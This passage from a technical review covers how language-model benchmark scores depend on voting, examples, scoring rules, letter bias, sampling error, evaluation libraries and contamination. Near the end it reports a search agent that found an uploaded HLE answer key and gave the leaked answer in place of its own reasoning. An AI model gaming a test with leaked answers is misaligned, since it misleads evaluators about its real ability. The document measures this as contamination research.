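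Voting was expensive at October 2024 prices. Running GPT-4o on all of MedQA with a few examples cost about $5 and scored about 88%. GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 and scored about 92%, while o1-preview with five votes per question cost about $500 and scored about 96%. A single answer per question from o1-preview was cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt.

### Voting over answers from reasoning models

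Reasoning could make voting less useful if it leads a model to the same mistake each time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. For each question, with eight attempts, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same:

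C = sum over the wrong answers a of nₐ × (nₐ − 1) ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong attempts and nₐ is the number of those with answer a. If there are six wrong attempts, four with answer B and two with answer C, the result is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ (6 × 5) = 0.47.

| Exam and model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 |
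| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The model's wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on, in these four comparisons and in six others on mathematics problems. This could be partly because the reasoning model gets only the most misleading questions wrong. But the difference remained in all nine comparisons with enough questions when Althoubi compared only those that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

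Voting still helped reasoning models about as much as one would expect. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, so Althoubi measured the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement:

share = (accuracy with eight votes − accuracy with one answer) ÷ (1 − accuracy with one answer)

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, voting achieved about 25% of the possible improvement for both reasoning models and other models. On the other four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, it achieved 16% for reasoning models and 9% for the others. Reasoning makes the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it also leaves fewer questions that most attempts get wrong. Weighting votes by measures of the model's confidence did not reliably beat a simple count in any of 280 tests.

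### Solved examples and reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about examples as Nori and colleagues did, but for another reasoning model. It reports that few-shot prompts consistently make the model perform worse, and it advises users to describe the problem, state the output format and leave out examples. This advice appears in a list of limitations, without scores to show the size of the effect.

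Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Harm to Help*. They suspected that the usual examples, written for older models, were worse than what a reasoning model could produce alone. So they used an embedding search to find the closest matches to each test question among 114,000 problems that DeepSeek R1 had solved with long reasoning, and used those as examples. They tested five downloadable reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion weights.

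Even these examples lowered the scores of all five models. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 points with three. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell by up to 35 points with three examples. Two of the models had learned to reason from R1's own output, so an unfamiliar style in the examples is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop.

Wang and colleagues describe two ways an example can mislead a model. The model may treat a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copy its steps, or it may fail to adapt a method that would have worked. In one test question, the model had to count the ways to choose chairs with no three in a row. The retrieved example showed how to list forbidden pairs. The model then ruled out any two neighbouring chairs, a stricter condition that gives a different count.

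Removing the examples before the model writes its final answer recovered part of the loss. A longer procedure did better: the model first compares the example with the test question and writes down what might carry over, then solves the question with those notes but without the example. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a version that also lets the model revise its reasoning scored 4.8 points higher on GPQA Diamond than the zero-shot prompt. The examples therefore contained useful information, but the models could not use it when the full text was in the prompt.

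Examples can still help a reasoning model when the task depends on a convention that it has to learn. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested R1 on sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. R1's accuracy rose from 76.8% with no examples to 91.3% with 30, which contradicts the claim that examples always hurt it. The labelled reviews show where the boundaries between neighbouring levels lie in that dataset, which the model cannot work out by reasoning alone. Multiple-choice exams have fewer such conventions.

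Other additions to the prompt can help reasoning models if the questions are hard enough. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) uses difficult questions from several medical exams. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini averaged 27.8% with a plain prompt, 32.7% with a step-by-step prompt and 35.1% with MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model discuss the case. Medprompt's results varied across datasets.

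### Medprompt on patient cases

Medprompt also gave uneven results outside exams, on patient cases that require a series of decisions. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, used 36 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case has up to five stages: listing possible diagnoses, taking immediate steps, choosing tests, making the final diagnosis and recommending treatment. At each stage the model chooses from a list that usually has several right options, and it sees the correct answers to the earlier stages.

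One study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's reasoning turned off. Its version of Medprompt used three examples and three shuffled votes. This raised GPT-4o's score from 30.8% to 50.7% on choosing tests, the hardest stage, where Llama gained 17.9 points and Gemini 13.5. But GPT-4o's score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and scores for recommending treatment fell for most or all of the models.

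Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that long prompts with several examples may distract a model from the details of the case. The scoring rule could also partly explain the results. A model's score is the share of the right options it chose, so choosing three of five right options scores 60%. Wrong choices don't lower the score, so a model that chose every option would score 100%. A prompt can therefore raise the score just by making the model choose more options, or lower it by making the model more selective. The team calculated separate measures that count wrong choices, but these are not part of the headline figures.

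The samples are also small. Only 21 cases include the test-choosing stage, and about 30% of those went into the pool of examples, leaving about 15 for evaluation. Few of the study's differences were statistically significant.

The way the team divided the cases may have put Medprompt, which relies on step-by-step reasoning, at a disadvantage. Cases that a model solved with a step-by-step prompt went into the example pool, and the rest went into the test set. The test sets therefore contained a large share of cases on which step-by-step reasoning had already failed.

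Retrieved examples did not reliably beat random ones in this study, but the comparison was a weak test of retrieval because the pools were small. The pool for the test-choosing stage had only about six cases, so with three examples per prompt, a random choice would on average include half of the cases that retrieval would have picked. The pool for listing diagnoses was larger, at about 11 cases, but even the most similar one might not have been very similar. In comparison, MedQA, where Medprompt got its best-known result, has about 10,000 training questions to search.

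## Scoring rules, chance variation and repeatability

Answer extraction, the rule that turns a model's output into an answer choice, can change a score more than many prompts do. In the MMLU tests by Jo and colleagues, it changed Qwen3 32B's score by 5 points.

### Ways to read an answer

Evaluators can compare the probabilities a model gives to the option letters, compare the probabilities of the options' full text, or search the model's written response for an answer.

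The probability of an option's text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long options tend to score lower. Some evaluators therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities. For an option of two tokens, this amounts to taking the square root of the product.

In an invented example, a model receives the sailor question, whose answer is B (vitamin C), in a prompt that lists the options and ends with "Answer:". It assigns these probabilities to the next token: "Scurvy" 40%, "B" 20%, "D" 12%, "A" 8%, "Vitamin" 5%, "C" 4%, "Iron" 4% and "Iodine" 1%. After "Vitamin", it assigns 70% to "C" and 30% to "D". With greedy decoding, the model writes "Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C."

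| Rule | What the software finds | Choice | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | B 20%, D 12%, A 8%, C 4% | B | Right |
| Most probable option text | Iron 4%, vitamin C 3.5%, vitamin D 1.5%, iodine 1% | A | Wrong |
| The same, corrected for length | Vitamin C 18.7%, vitamin D 12.2%, iron 4%, iodine 1% | B | Right |
| Text must begin with a letter from A to D | "Scurvy" | None | Wrong |
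| First capital A, B, C or D standing alone in the text | The "C" in "vitamin C" | C | Wrong |

The sentence is correct, but three of the five rules mark it wrong. The last rule even credits the model with choosing iodine.

A second language model could read the sentence and match it to option B. Some benchmarks grade answers this way, but Epoch AI warns that the choice of second model can change the score considerably.

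### Three programs for one exam

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that LLaMA 65B's MMLU score was far below the one its developers had published. Hugging Face, which runs the ranking, explained the gap in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* It had compared three programs, which all put five solved examples in the prompt.

The original MMLU code takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. HELM, a testing program from Stanford University, gives credit only if the model produces the right letter. The Harness, a program from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of full answers, each a letter and its option's text. The prompts also differed slightly. For instance, the Harness left out the line naming the subject and put "Choices:" before the options.

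| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Scores from the original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points. The Harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by almost 15 points, raised Falcon 7B's by almost 10, and moved Falcon 40B from third place to first.

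The three weakest models scored close to the guessing rate when scored on the letter they picked, but clearly above it when scored on the full answers. They may have known some of the relevant material but not learned to match letters to options. If so, scoring by letter partly measures whether a model can handle the exam format.

EleutherAI's contributors later changed the Harness to match the original code. Hugging Face points out that only four tokens count under the original rule, so a model can get credit for a letter it would never have written. In one illustration, the most probable next token was the word "Zygote". The rule also requires token probabilities, which developers of commercial models do not always provide.

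### Favoured letters

A model can also be biased toward a letter, regardless of the answer it labels. Liévin and colleagues counted how often InstructGPT chose each letter on the 1,273 MedQA questions.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the key | 353 | 309 | 346 | 265 |
| Chosen with the direct prompt | 155 | 299 | 405 | 414 |
| Chosen with "Let's think step by step" | 421 | 240 | 291 | 321 |

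With the direct prompt, InstructGPT chose A only 155 times, so it must have missed at least 198 of the 353 questions whose answer was A. A model with perfect medical knowledge that had to use the letters in these proportions could score at most 84%:

(155 + 299 + 346 + 265) ÷ 1,273 = 83.7%

The team then shuffled the options and repeated the test. A was now the correct answer 317 times, but InstructGPT chose it only 138 times, so the preference came from the model, not the exam. They suggest that the model falls back on a default letter when it has no clear answer. D may be the default for the direct prompt because it is the option closest to where the model writes its answer. Written reasoning often starts with option A, which could explain why A became more common with the step-by-step prompt.

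Solved examples reduced the bias. Codex chose A 163 times with a zero-shot direct prompt, 254 times with five examples, and 334 times with five examples and step-by-step reasoning.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested how such preferences affect rankings. They gave MMLU to 11 models and moved the right answer to the same position in every question. The table shows four of the models.

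| Model | Usual order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 46.4% | 30.8% | 69.4% | 50.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.4% | 56.5% | 67.4% | 69.9% | 66.5% |
| Yi 34B | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |

The paper reports that models moved by up to eight places, as the chat version of Llama 2 7B did when the answer was always B. But in the paper's own scores, the base version of Llama 2 7B moved further, from last place to first, when the answer was always A.

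No real exam has the same answer throughout, so this is a stress test. Alzahrani and colleagues tried a milder change, shuffling the options, on about 300 questions from three subjects. They first rewrote options such as "All of the above" that depend on their position. After the shuffle, Yi 6B dropped from third place to ninth. Replacing the letters with unusual symbols lowered every model's accuracy. Two other edits, removing the subject's name from the instruction and writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely changed the ranking.

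They also gave models five examples that all had the same answer letter, and report drops of 12 to 28 points. These drops are probably overstated, because Yi 6B's baseline of 63.2% appears to cover all of MMLU, while the scores with same-letter examples cover only three subjects. On the three subjects in the shuffling test, which may be the same ones, Yi 6B scored about 41% even with the usual order and no examples.

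The scoring rule also affected the bias. Comparing letters gave the highest scores and the strongest bias. Scoring each option without showing the others nearly removed the bias, because the prompt contained no list, but it usually lowered accuracy. As a compromise, Alzahrani and colleagues recommend listing all the options and comparing the probabilities of their text, though they acknowledge that rankings still change under this rule. An evaluator can also ask each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and average the results, but this quadruples the number of model runs.

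### How far chance can move a score

An exam contains only some of the questions that its writers could have asked, and a different selection would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. It is 1.4 points for a score near 50% on MedQA's 1,273 questions, and 3.0 points for a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so the GPQA interval is roughly 71% to 83%.

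Codex scored 60.2% on MedQA in 2022, just above the passing score of 60%, with a confidence interval of 57.5% to 62.9%. If its long-run accuracy on such questions were exactly 60%, it would score 60.2% or more almost half the time. The result therefore suggests that Codex's accuracy is near the passing score, but not whether it is above or below it.

Codex still got more than 60% of these particular questions right. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions that they represent. The formula above suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and only the model's own randomness matters.

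Running the exam several times reduces the two kinds of uncertainty by very different amounts. With r runs, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(W ÷ (n × r))

generalized accuracy: √((V + W ÷ r) ÷ n)

W measures how much the model's result on the same question varies between runs, and V measures how much its chance of success varies between questions. Suppose a model always solves 70% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, never solves 16%, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 14%. Its average score is 77%, W is 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035, and V is 0.142.

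| Runs | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 16 | 0.3 points | 2.7 points |

After 16 runs, the evaluator knows the model's accuracy on these 198 questions to within a fraction of a percentage point. Most of the uncertainty about its accuracy on similar questions remains, and only testing more questions can reduce it.

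Repeated runs also distinguish a model that always solves the same 60% of the questions from one that has a 60% chance on each, though both average 60%. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about small tables and a set of logic problems. Compared with the logic problems, their results on the table problems were more consistent between attempts at the same problem but varied more from one problem to another. Meincke and colleagues at Wharton also asked their models each question repeatedly in their 2025 tests of prompts, so that one lucky answer could not decide a result.

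### Two prompts on the same questions

A comparison of two prompts involves two uncertain scores. If the evaluator tried each prompt on a separate set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(1.4² + 1.4²) = 2.0 points

In 2022, adding passages retrieved with BM25 to InstructGPT's direct prompt raised its score by 1.3 points. If two equally good prompts were each tested on a separate set of questions, their scores would differ by at least that much about half the time. Adding passages to Codex's step-by-step prompt lowered its score by 5.7 points, which is harder to attribute to chance because it is almost three standard errors.

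But Liévin and colleagues used the same questions for both prompts, which allows a more sensitive test. A question that the model gets right with both prompts, or wrong with both, favours neither of them. Only the questions whose result changes carry information about the difference. If b questions change from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, then

difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) ÷ n

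The gain of 1.3 points is about 17 questions. Whether it is convincing depends on how many questions changed result in total, which the published scores do not include. The table shows three possible totals.

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 20 | 0.6 points | 2.3 |
| 59 | 42 | 0.8 points | 1.7 |
| 159 | 142 | 1.4 points | 1.0 |

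A difference is commonly considered statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors. The BM25 gain would meet that standard only if fewer than about 75 of InstructGPT's results had changed. In Buskila's test of retrieved passages on the same exam, 301 of Gemma 3's results changed. If InstructGPT's results changed at a similar rate, the BM25 gain could easily be due to chance.

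Pairing helps most when two prompts lead to nearly the same answers. Near 50% accuracy, an evaluator needs about 4,800 questions per prompt to detect a 2-point difference at this standard if each prompt gets a separate set. If both prompts are tested on the same questions and the result changes on 15% of them, about 1,440 questions are enough. The paired calculation requires a record of which questions the model got right with each prompt, and most papers publish only the totals.

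### Picking a prompt on 100 questions

Small samples are especially risky when an evaluator uses them to choose a prompt. Before their main experiments, Liévin and colleagues tried the direct prompt and 29 step-by-step wordings on 100 MedQA development questions. They then ran the direct prompt and five of the wordings on the full test set.

| Instruction | 100 development questions | 1,273 test questions |
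|---|---|---|
| Derive the differential diagnosis | 48% | 45.1% |
| Use inductive reasoning, given the medical nature of the question | 48% | 46.0% |
| Differentiate, reasoning like a medical expert | 47% | 45.6% |
| Think step by step like a medical expert | 43% | 46.8% |
| Think step by step | 40% | 47.1% |
| None (direct prompt) | 39% | 46.0% |

The five wordings ranked in almost the reverse order on the test compared with the small sample. The instruction to derive the differential diagnosis tied for first out of 30 on the small sample but came last of the five on the test, while the plain "Let's think step by step" did the opposite.

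With 100 questions, the standard error of a score is about 5 points. The 30 scores ranged from 31% to 48%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Equally good prompts would have varied about this much if each had been tested on a separate set of 100 questions. Testing them all on the same questions should reduce the variation, so some of the lowest-scoring prompts probably were worse than the others. But the best prompt cannot be identified from these scores. Even the 2-point range on the full test could be due to chance.

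When many prompts are compared, the highest score is usually too high, because chance as well as good wording has often helped the top prompt. Liévin and colleagues reduced this problem by treating the top half of the list as equally promising and by reporting results for all five of the wordings they chose. Nori and colleagues held back questions until the Medprompt prompt was final, so the selection did not inflate the score on those questions.

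### GPQA Diamond in four libraries

Most evaluators use a library, a shared program that runs many models on many exams, instead of writing their own testing code. Epoch AI compared how four libraries present GPQA Diamond.

| Library | Asks for reasoning | Requested answer format | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's Harness | Yes | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | 0.5 |
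| OpenAI's gpt-oss scripts | No | The letter of the option | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss at high effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. A 6-point gap between two single runs with these scores would be only 1.4 standard errors, and a gap that size is even more likely to arise by chance between the highest and lowest of several scores. Repeating the test with identical settings produced scores in the same range. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple exams like this one.

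The company that runs the model can matter more. Evaluators often rent access to a downloadable model instead of running it themselves, and several companies may offer the same one. Epoch AI tested several models this way on GPQA Diamond, averaging four runs, and found that every model's score varied with the provider. Some providers refused requests because there were too many, returned empty or unfinished answers, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. One did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same score. These problems affected newer models more than established ones.

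Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. If a share e of requests fails in this way, and the failures have nothing to do with the difficulty of the questions, then

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e)

A 5% failure rate would lower a score of 80% to 76%. Epoch AI normally fixes such errors before it publishes scores, so the experiment shows what can happen to a less careful evaluator.

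In a separate check, Epoch AI compared its GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for eight leading models, one from each developer. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's to 2.8 points above, and none of the differences was significant. For GPT-5, OpenAI published 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%.

This is good evidence against large exaggerations but a weak test for small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points include uncertainty from the choice of questions, even though both scores in each pair come from the same 198 questions. A paired comparison might detect a two-point difference that this test would miss. The 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI could not explain, shows that large mismatches occur.

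### Fixed prompts and optimised prompts

One way to make scores comparable is to give every model the same prompt, as HELM usually does for its public rankings, but that prompt may suit some models better than others.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, compared HELM's zero-shot prompt with four alternatives. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini on seven benchmarks. The first alternative kept HELM's instruction but changed the layout, and the second also asked for step-by-step reasoning. For the other two, software used questions outside the test set to search for good examples in one case, and for good examples and instructions together in the other.

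The three prompts with reasoning raised scores by an average of 4 points, about 5 for the ordinary models and 2 for o3-mini. Nearly all of this came from the request to reason. The average over all models and benchmarks was 64.6% with HELM's prompt, 64.9% with the new layout, 68.5% with step-by-step reasoning and 68.6% with the optimised prompts. The two searches added about 1,700 tokens to every question and raised the average by only 0.1 points over step-by-step reasoning.

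When Aali and colleagues took each model's best score from any prompt, the order of two models reversed on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1%, 76.3% | 78.4%, 80.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0%, 81.1% | 84.2%, 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0%, 21.0% | 34.7%, 35.3% |

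Only the reversal on GSM8K is clear. The confidence intervals for the best MMLU-Pro scores overlap, and the two models are practically tied on MedCalc-Bench. More strikingly, Claude gained 14 points on MedCalc-Bench and closed a large gap. The best scores are also slightly too high, because the team picked them using the test results.

Changing only the prompt's layout sometimes changed the score. On GPQA, o3-mini scored 57.6% with HELM's prompt and 66.6% with the same instruction in a new layout. Answers may have been easier to score when the prompt specified a field for them, but the published results are not enough to confirm this.

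### Prompting techniques that failed to replicate

A technique that raised scores in one experiment may not raise them in the next. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested five claims about prompting on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They manually checked questions from five reasoning benchmarks and kept 150 sound ones from each.

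| Change to the prompt | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 0 points |
| Telling the model that it is an expert | +1 point |
| Adding an emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career" | +1 point |
| Describing the user as very educated, or as very uneducated | −1 point in both cases |
| Repeating the question | Significant gains for the two Llama 3 models only |

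The step-by-step prompting result is consistent with newer models' tendency to reason without being prompted to. GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters without the instruction and 931 with it.

Vaugrante and colleagues also found a selection effect in the original study of emotional appeals, which reported a relative improvement of 115%. That study tested 11 phrases and emphasised the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the study's data over all 11 phrases, the relative improvement on the same tasks was about 4%.

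Their tests could easily have missed small effects for a single model on a single benchmark. With 150 questions and scores around 80%, a difference must be at least about 9 points to be significant in their unpaired test. One of the 30 step-by-step comparisons was significant, an 11-point drop for Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA, but chance alone would produce one or two such results among that many comparisons. The averages over all models and benchmarks rest on far more answers and are better evidence that these techniques now have little effect.

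### What a repeatable report states

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 of voluntary practices for testing language models, covering how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyse and report results. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST asks in the draft for confidence intervals or standard errors alongside scores.

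In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of public institutes with members from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance document. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) introduces the guidance, which does not cover the design of new tests or the interpretation of results (NAAIMES, 2026).

The errors and discrepancies in published scores suggest what another team would need to repeat a test. The table gives an invented example of a complete entry.

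| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the runs |
| Questions | All 1,273 MedQA test questions, four options, original order |
| Prompt | Full text, including any system message; five fixed examples, printed in an appendix |
| Retrieved text | Three 100-word passages per question, BM25, a Wikipedia copy with its date |
| Generation | Temperature 0.5, medium reasoning effort, limit of 16,000 tokens |
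| Attempts | Four separate runs, averaged; no voting |
| Scoring | Letter after the last "Answer:"; 9 outputs without a letter counted as wrong |
| Failed requests | 14, all repeated successfully |
| Choice of prompt | Best of six prompts on 500 development questions |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 1.2 points for generalized accuracy |
| Outputs | Every prompt, response and mark, in a public file |

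Test dates matter because a company can change a model without changing its name. Vaugrante and colleagues report theirs, 6 to 17 June 2024, for this reason.

The file of outputs lets readers apply another scoring rule, check whether a model favours certain answer letters, or run a paired comparison without paying for a new test. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) sets an example by publishing all of its prompts and the models' responses, along with a separate score for each of the 57 subjects.

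Researchers can now study retired models, such as the 2022 versions of InstructGPT and Codex, only through their saved outputs. Liévin and colleagues released a collection of the reasoning chains from their experiments, which other researchers can still read and re-mark.

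## Test answers that enter through retrieval

Readers can also use a public file of prompts and responses to check whether a prompt already contained the answer. The four routes of contamination differ in when the answer reaches the model and in how much an outsider can check. In the table, a datastore is a fixed collection of passages to search.

| Route | When the answer reaches the model | What an outsider can check |
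|---|---|---|
| Training data | Before the test, as small changes to the weights | Usually little, because few developers publish this text |
| Example pool | During the test, as a solved question | The whole pool |
| Datastore | During the test, as a reference passage | Everything, if the evaluator publishes it |
| Live web search | During the test, on a page the model opens | Only the pages in the log |

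Even developers can be unsure whether their training data contained test answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.8% without tools on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, but adds that contamination may have inflated it.

### Why a search finds the test question

A search returns the texts that most resemble the query, so when the query is a test question, the best match is a copy of that question. BM25 finds every word of the query in the copy, and an embedding search with a single encoder gives an exact copy a cosine similarity of 1. A web page that reprints the sailor question will therefore outrank a good article on scurvy, and such pages often print the answer too.

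One copy of a test answer also matters more in a datastore than in training data. A model may not recall a page it saw once in training, but a search can find that page among billions of passages and put it in the prompt.

Some passages give away an answer without being contamination. A textbook sentence saying that scurvy results from a lack of vitamin C answers the sailor question, but it would also help with a new question about scurvy. A page that pairs the sailor question with the letter B is contamination because it helps only with that question.

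PubMedQA falls in between. A PubMed search can return the full abstract, including the conclusion that the standard form of the exam leaves out. Looking up the study is a sensible way to answer a research question, but the benchmark then no longer tests reading as it was designed to.

### Filtering by overlap

Evaluators who build their own datastore can remove copies before the test. Lyu and colleagues removed every paragraph from CompactDS that had a 13-gram Jaccard similarity of more than 70% to any test question. A 13-gram is a run of 13 consecutive words, and the similarity is

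J = (13-grams found in both texts) ÷ (13-grams found in either text)

MedQA questions average 117 words. A question of that length has 117 − 12 = 105 different 13-grams if none repeats. The table applies the rule to invented paragraphs based on such a question.

| Paragraph | In both | In either | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 105 | 105 | 100% | Removed |
| Copy followed by a 20-word answer | 105 | 125 | 84% | Removed |
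| Copy followed by a 60-word explanation | 105 | 165 | 64% | Kept |
| Copy with one word changed | 92 | 118 | 78% | Removed |
| Copy with two words changed, far apart | 79 | 131 | 60% | Kept |
| Complete paraphrase of the same length | 0 | 210 | 0% | Kept |

Changing one word in the middle of the text alters 13 of its 13-grams, so two changes are enough to get past the filter. An exact copy also gets through if the same paragraph contains 45 or more other words. Short questions are even harder to catch. Without its options, the sailor question has 14 words and only two 13-grams. Adding the answer "Vitamin C" makes four, which lowers the similarity to 50%.

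Lyu and colleagues measured the filter's effect on eight single-source datastores. Scores fell slightly on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGI Eval (a collection of questions from admission tests and similar exams). They rose slightly on GPQA and considerably on MATH. The team suspects that near-copies of a question can disrupt the model's chain of thought, in which case filtering them out could raise scores.

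The team filtered more strictly in their Google Search experiment, removing any paragraph that shared even one 13-gram with the question and blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. The table shows the scores of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Exam | No passages | Google, filtered | Google, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 70.5% | 73.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8% | 42.8% | 46.4% |
| GPQA | 29.9% | 31.9% | 33.3% |

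Filtering removed 62% of the apparent gain from Google on MMLU, 55% on MMLU-Pro and 41% on GPQA. Some of the removed gain may have come from legitimate help, since a useful paragraph can share a 13-word definition with a question. Even the strict rule misses paraphrases, and it can miss an answer that is in a separate paragraph from the question.

CompactDS had the looser of the two filtering rules, which also affects its comparison with Google but probably did not decide the result. With unfiltered Google results, the model scored 46.4% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 49.1% when it used the same number of passages from CompactDS.

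### Near-copies in the example pool

Retrieved examples can also put a test answer in the prompt if the training set they come from contains a reworded test question, as happens with Natural Questions.

It is less clear how common near-copies are in MedQA and MedMCQA. MedMCQA looks more exposed because its training questions include mock tests, whose writers may reuse questions from past exams. Near-copies probably had little effect on Medprompt's MedQA score. Retrieving similar examples added only about 1.1 points, and near-copies can explain only part of that gain unless the other retrieved examples lowered the score.

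An evaluator can check this by finding the nearest training question for each test question, then recalculating the score without the test questions that have a near-copy. The search must match on meaning as well as shared words, or it will miss the same paraphrases that an overlap filter misses.

### Agents that find the answer key

A search agent is a model that writes its own search queries, opens pages and repeats this until it produces an answer. The evaluator cannot filter the whole web in advance.

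In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from Perplexity on GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert-written questions). They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name.

This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of HLE, and gave the uploaded answer instead.

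The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 points. A drop of that size on 3.4% of an exam lowers the total score by only about half a point, which matters mainly when leading models' scores are very close.

Hugging Face was probably not the only source of test answers. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with an unrestricted search. Later pages had therefore helped raise the scores, though not necessarily by supplying copied answers. GPQA scores hardly changed under any restriction, even with search turned off.

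### Three levels of leakage

A Hugging Face address does not prove that the agent saw an answer, and answers also appear on many other sites. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three levels of leakage.

| Level | What the search returns | How the team detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | An address that suggests a benchmark or exam site | A list of address patterns |
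| Question context | The question's wording, without the answer | Longest run of text shared with the question, divided by the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its answer | Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the retrieved text |

The metadata test is loose because its patterns include words as general as "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test might count. The test for explicit answers is strict, since it requires a long word-for-word match with the question as well as the answer. In a check against human labels on one exam, this test found 83% of the leaks with no false alarms.

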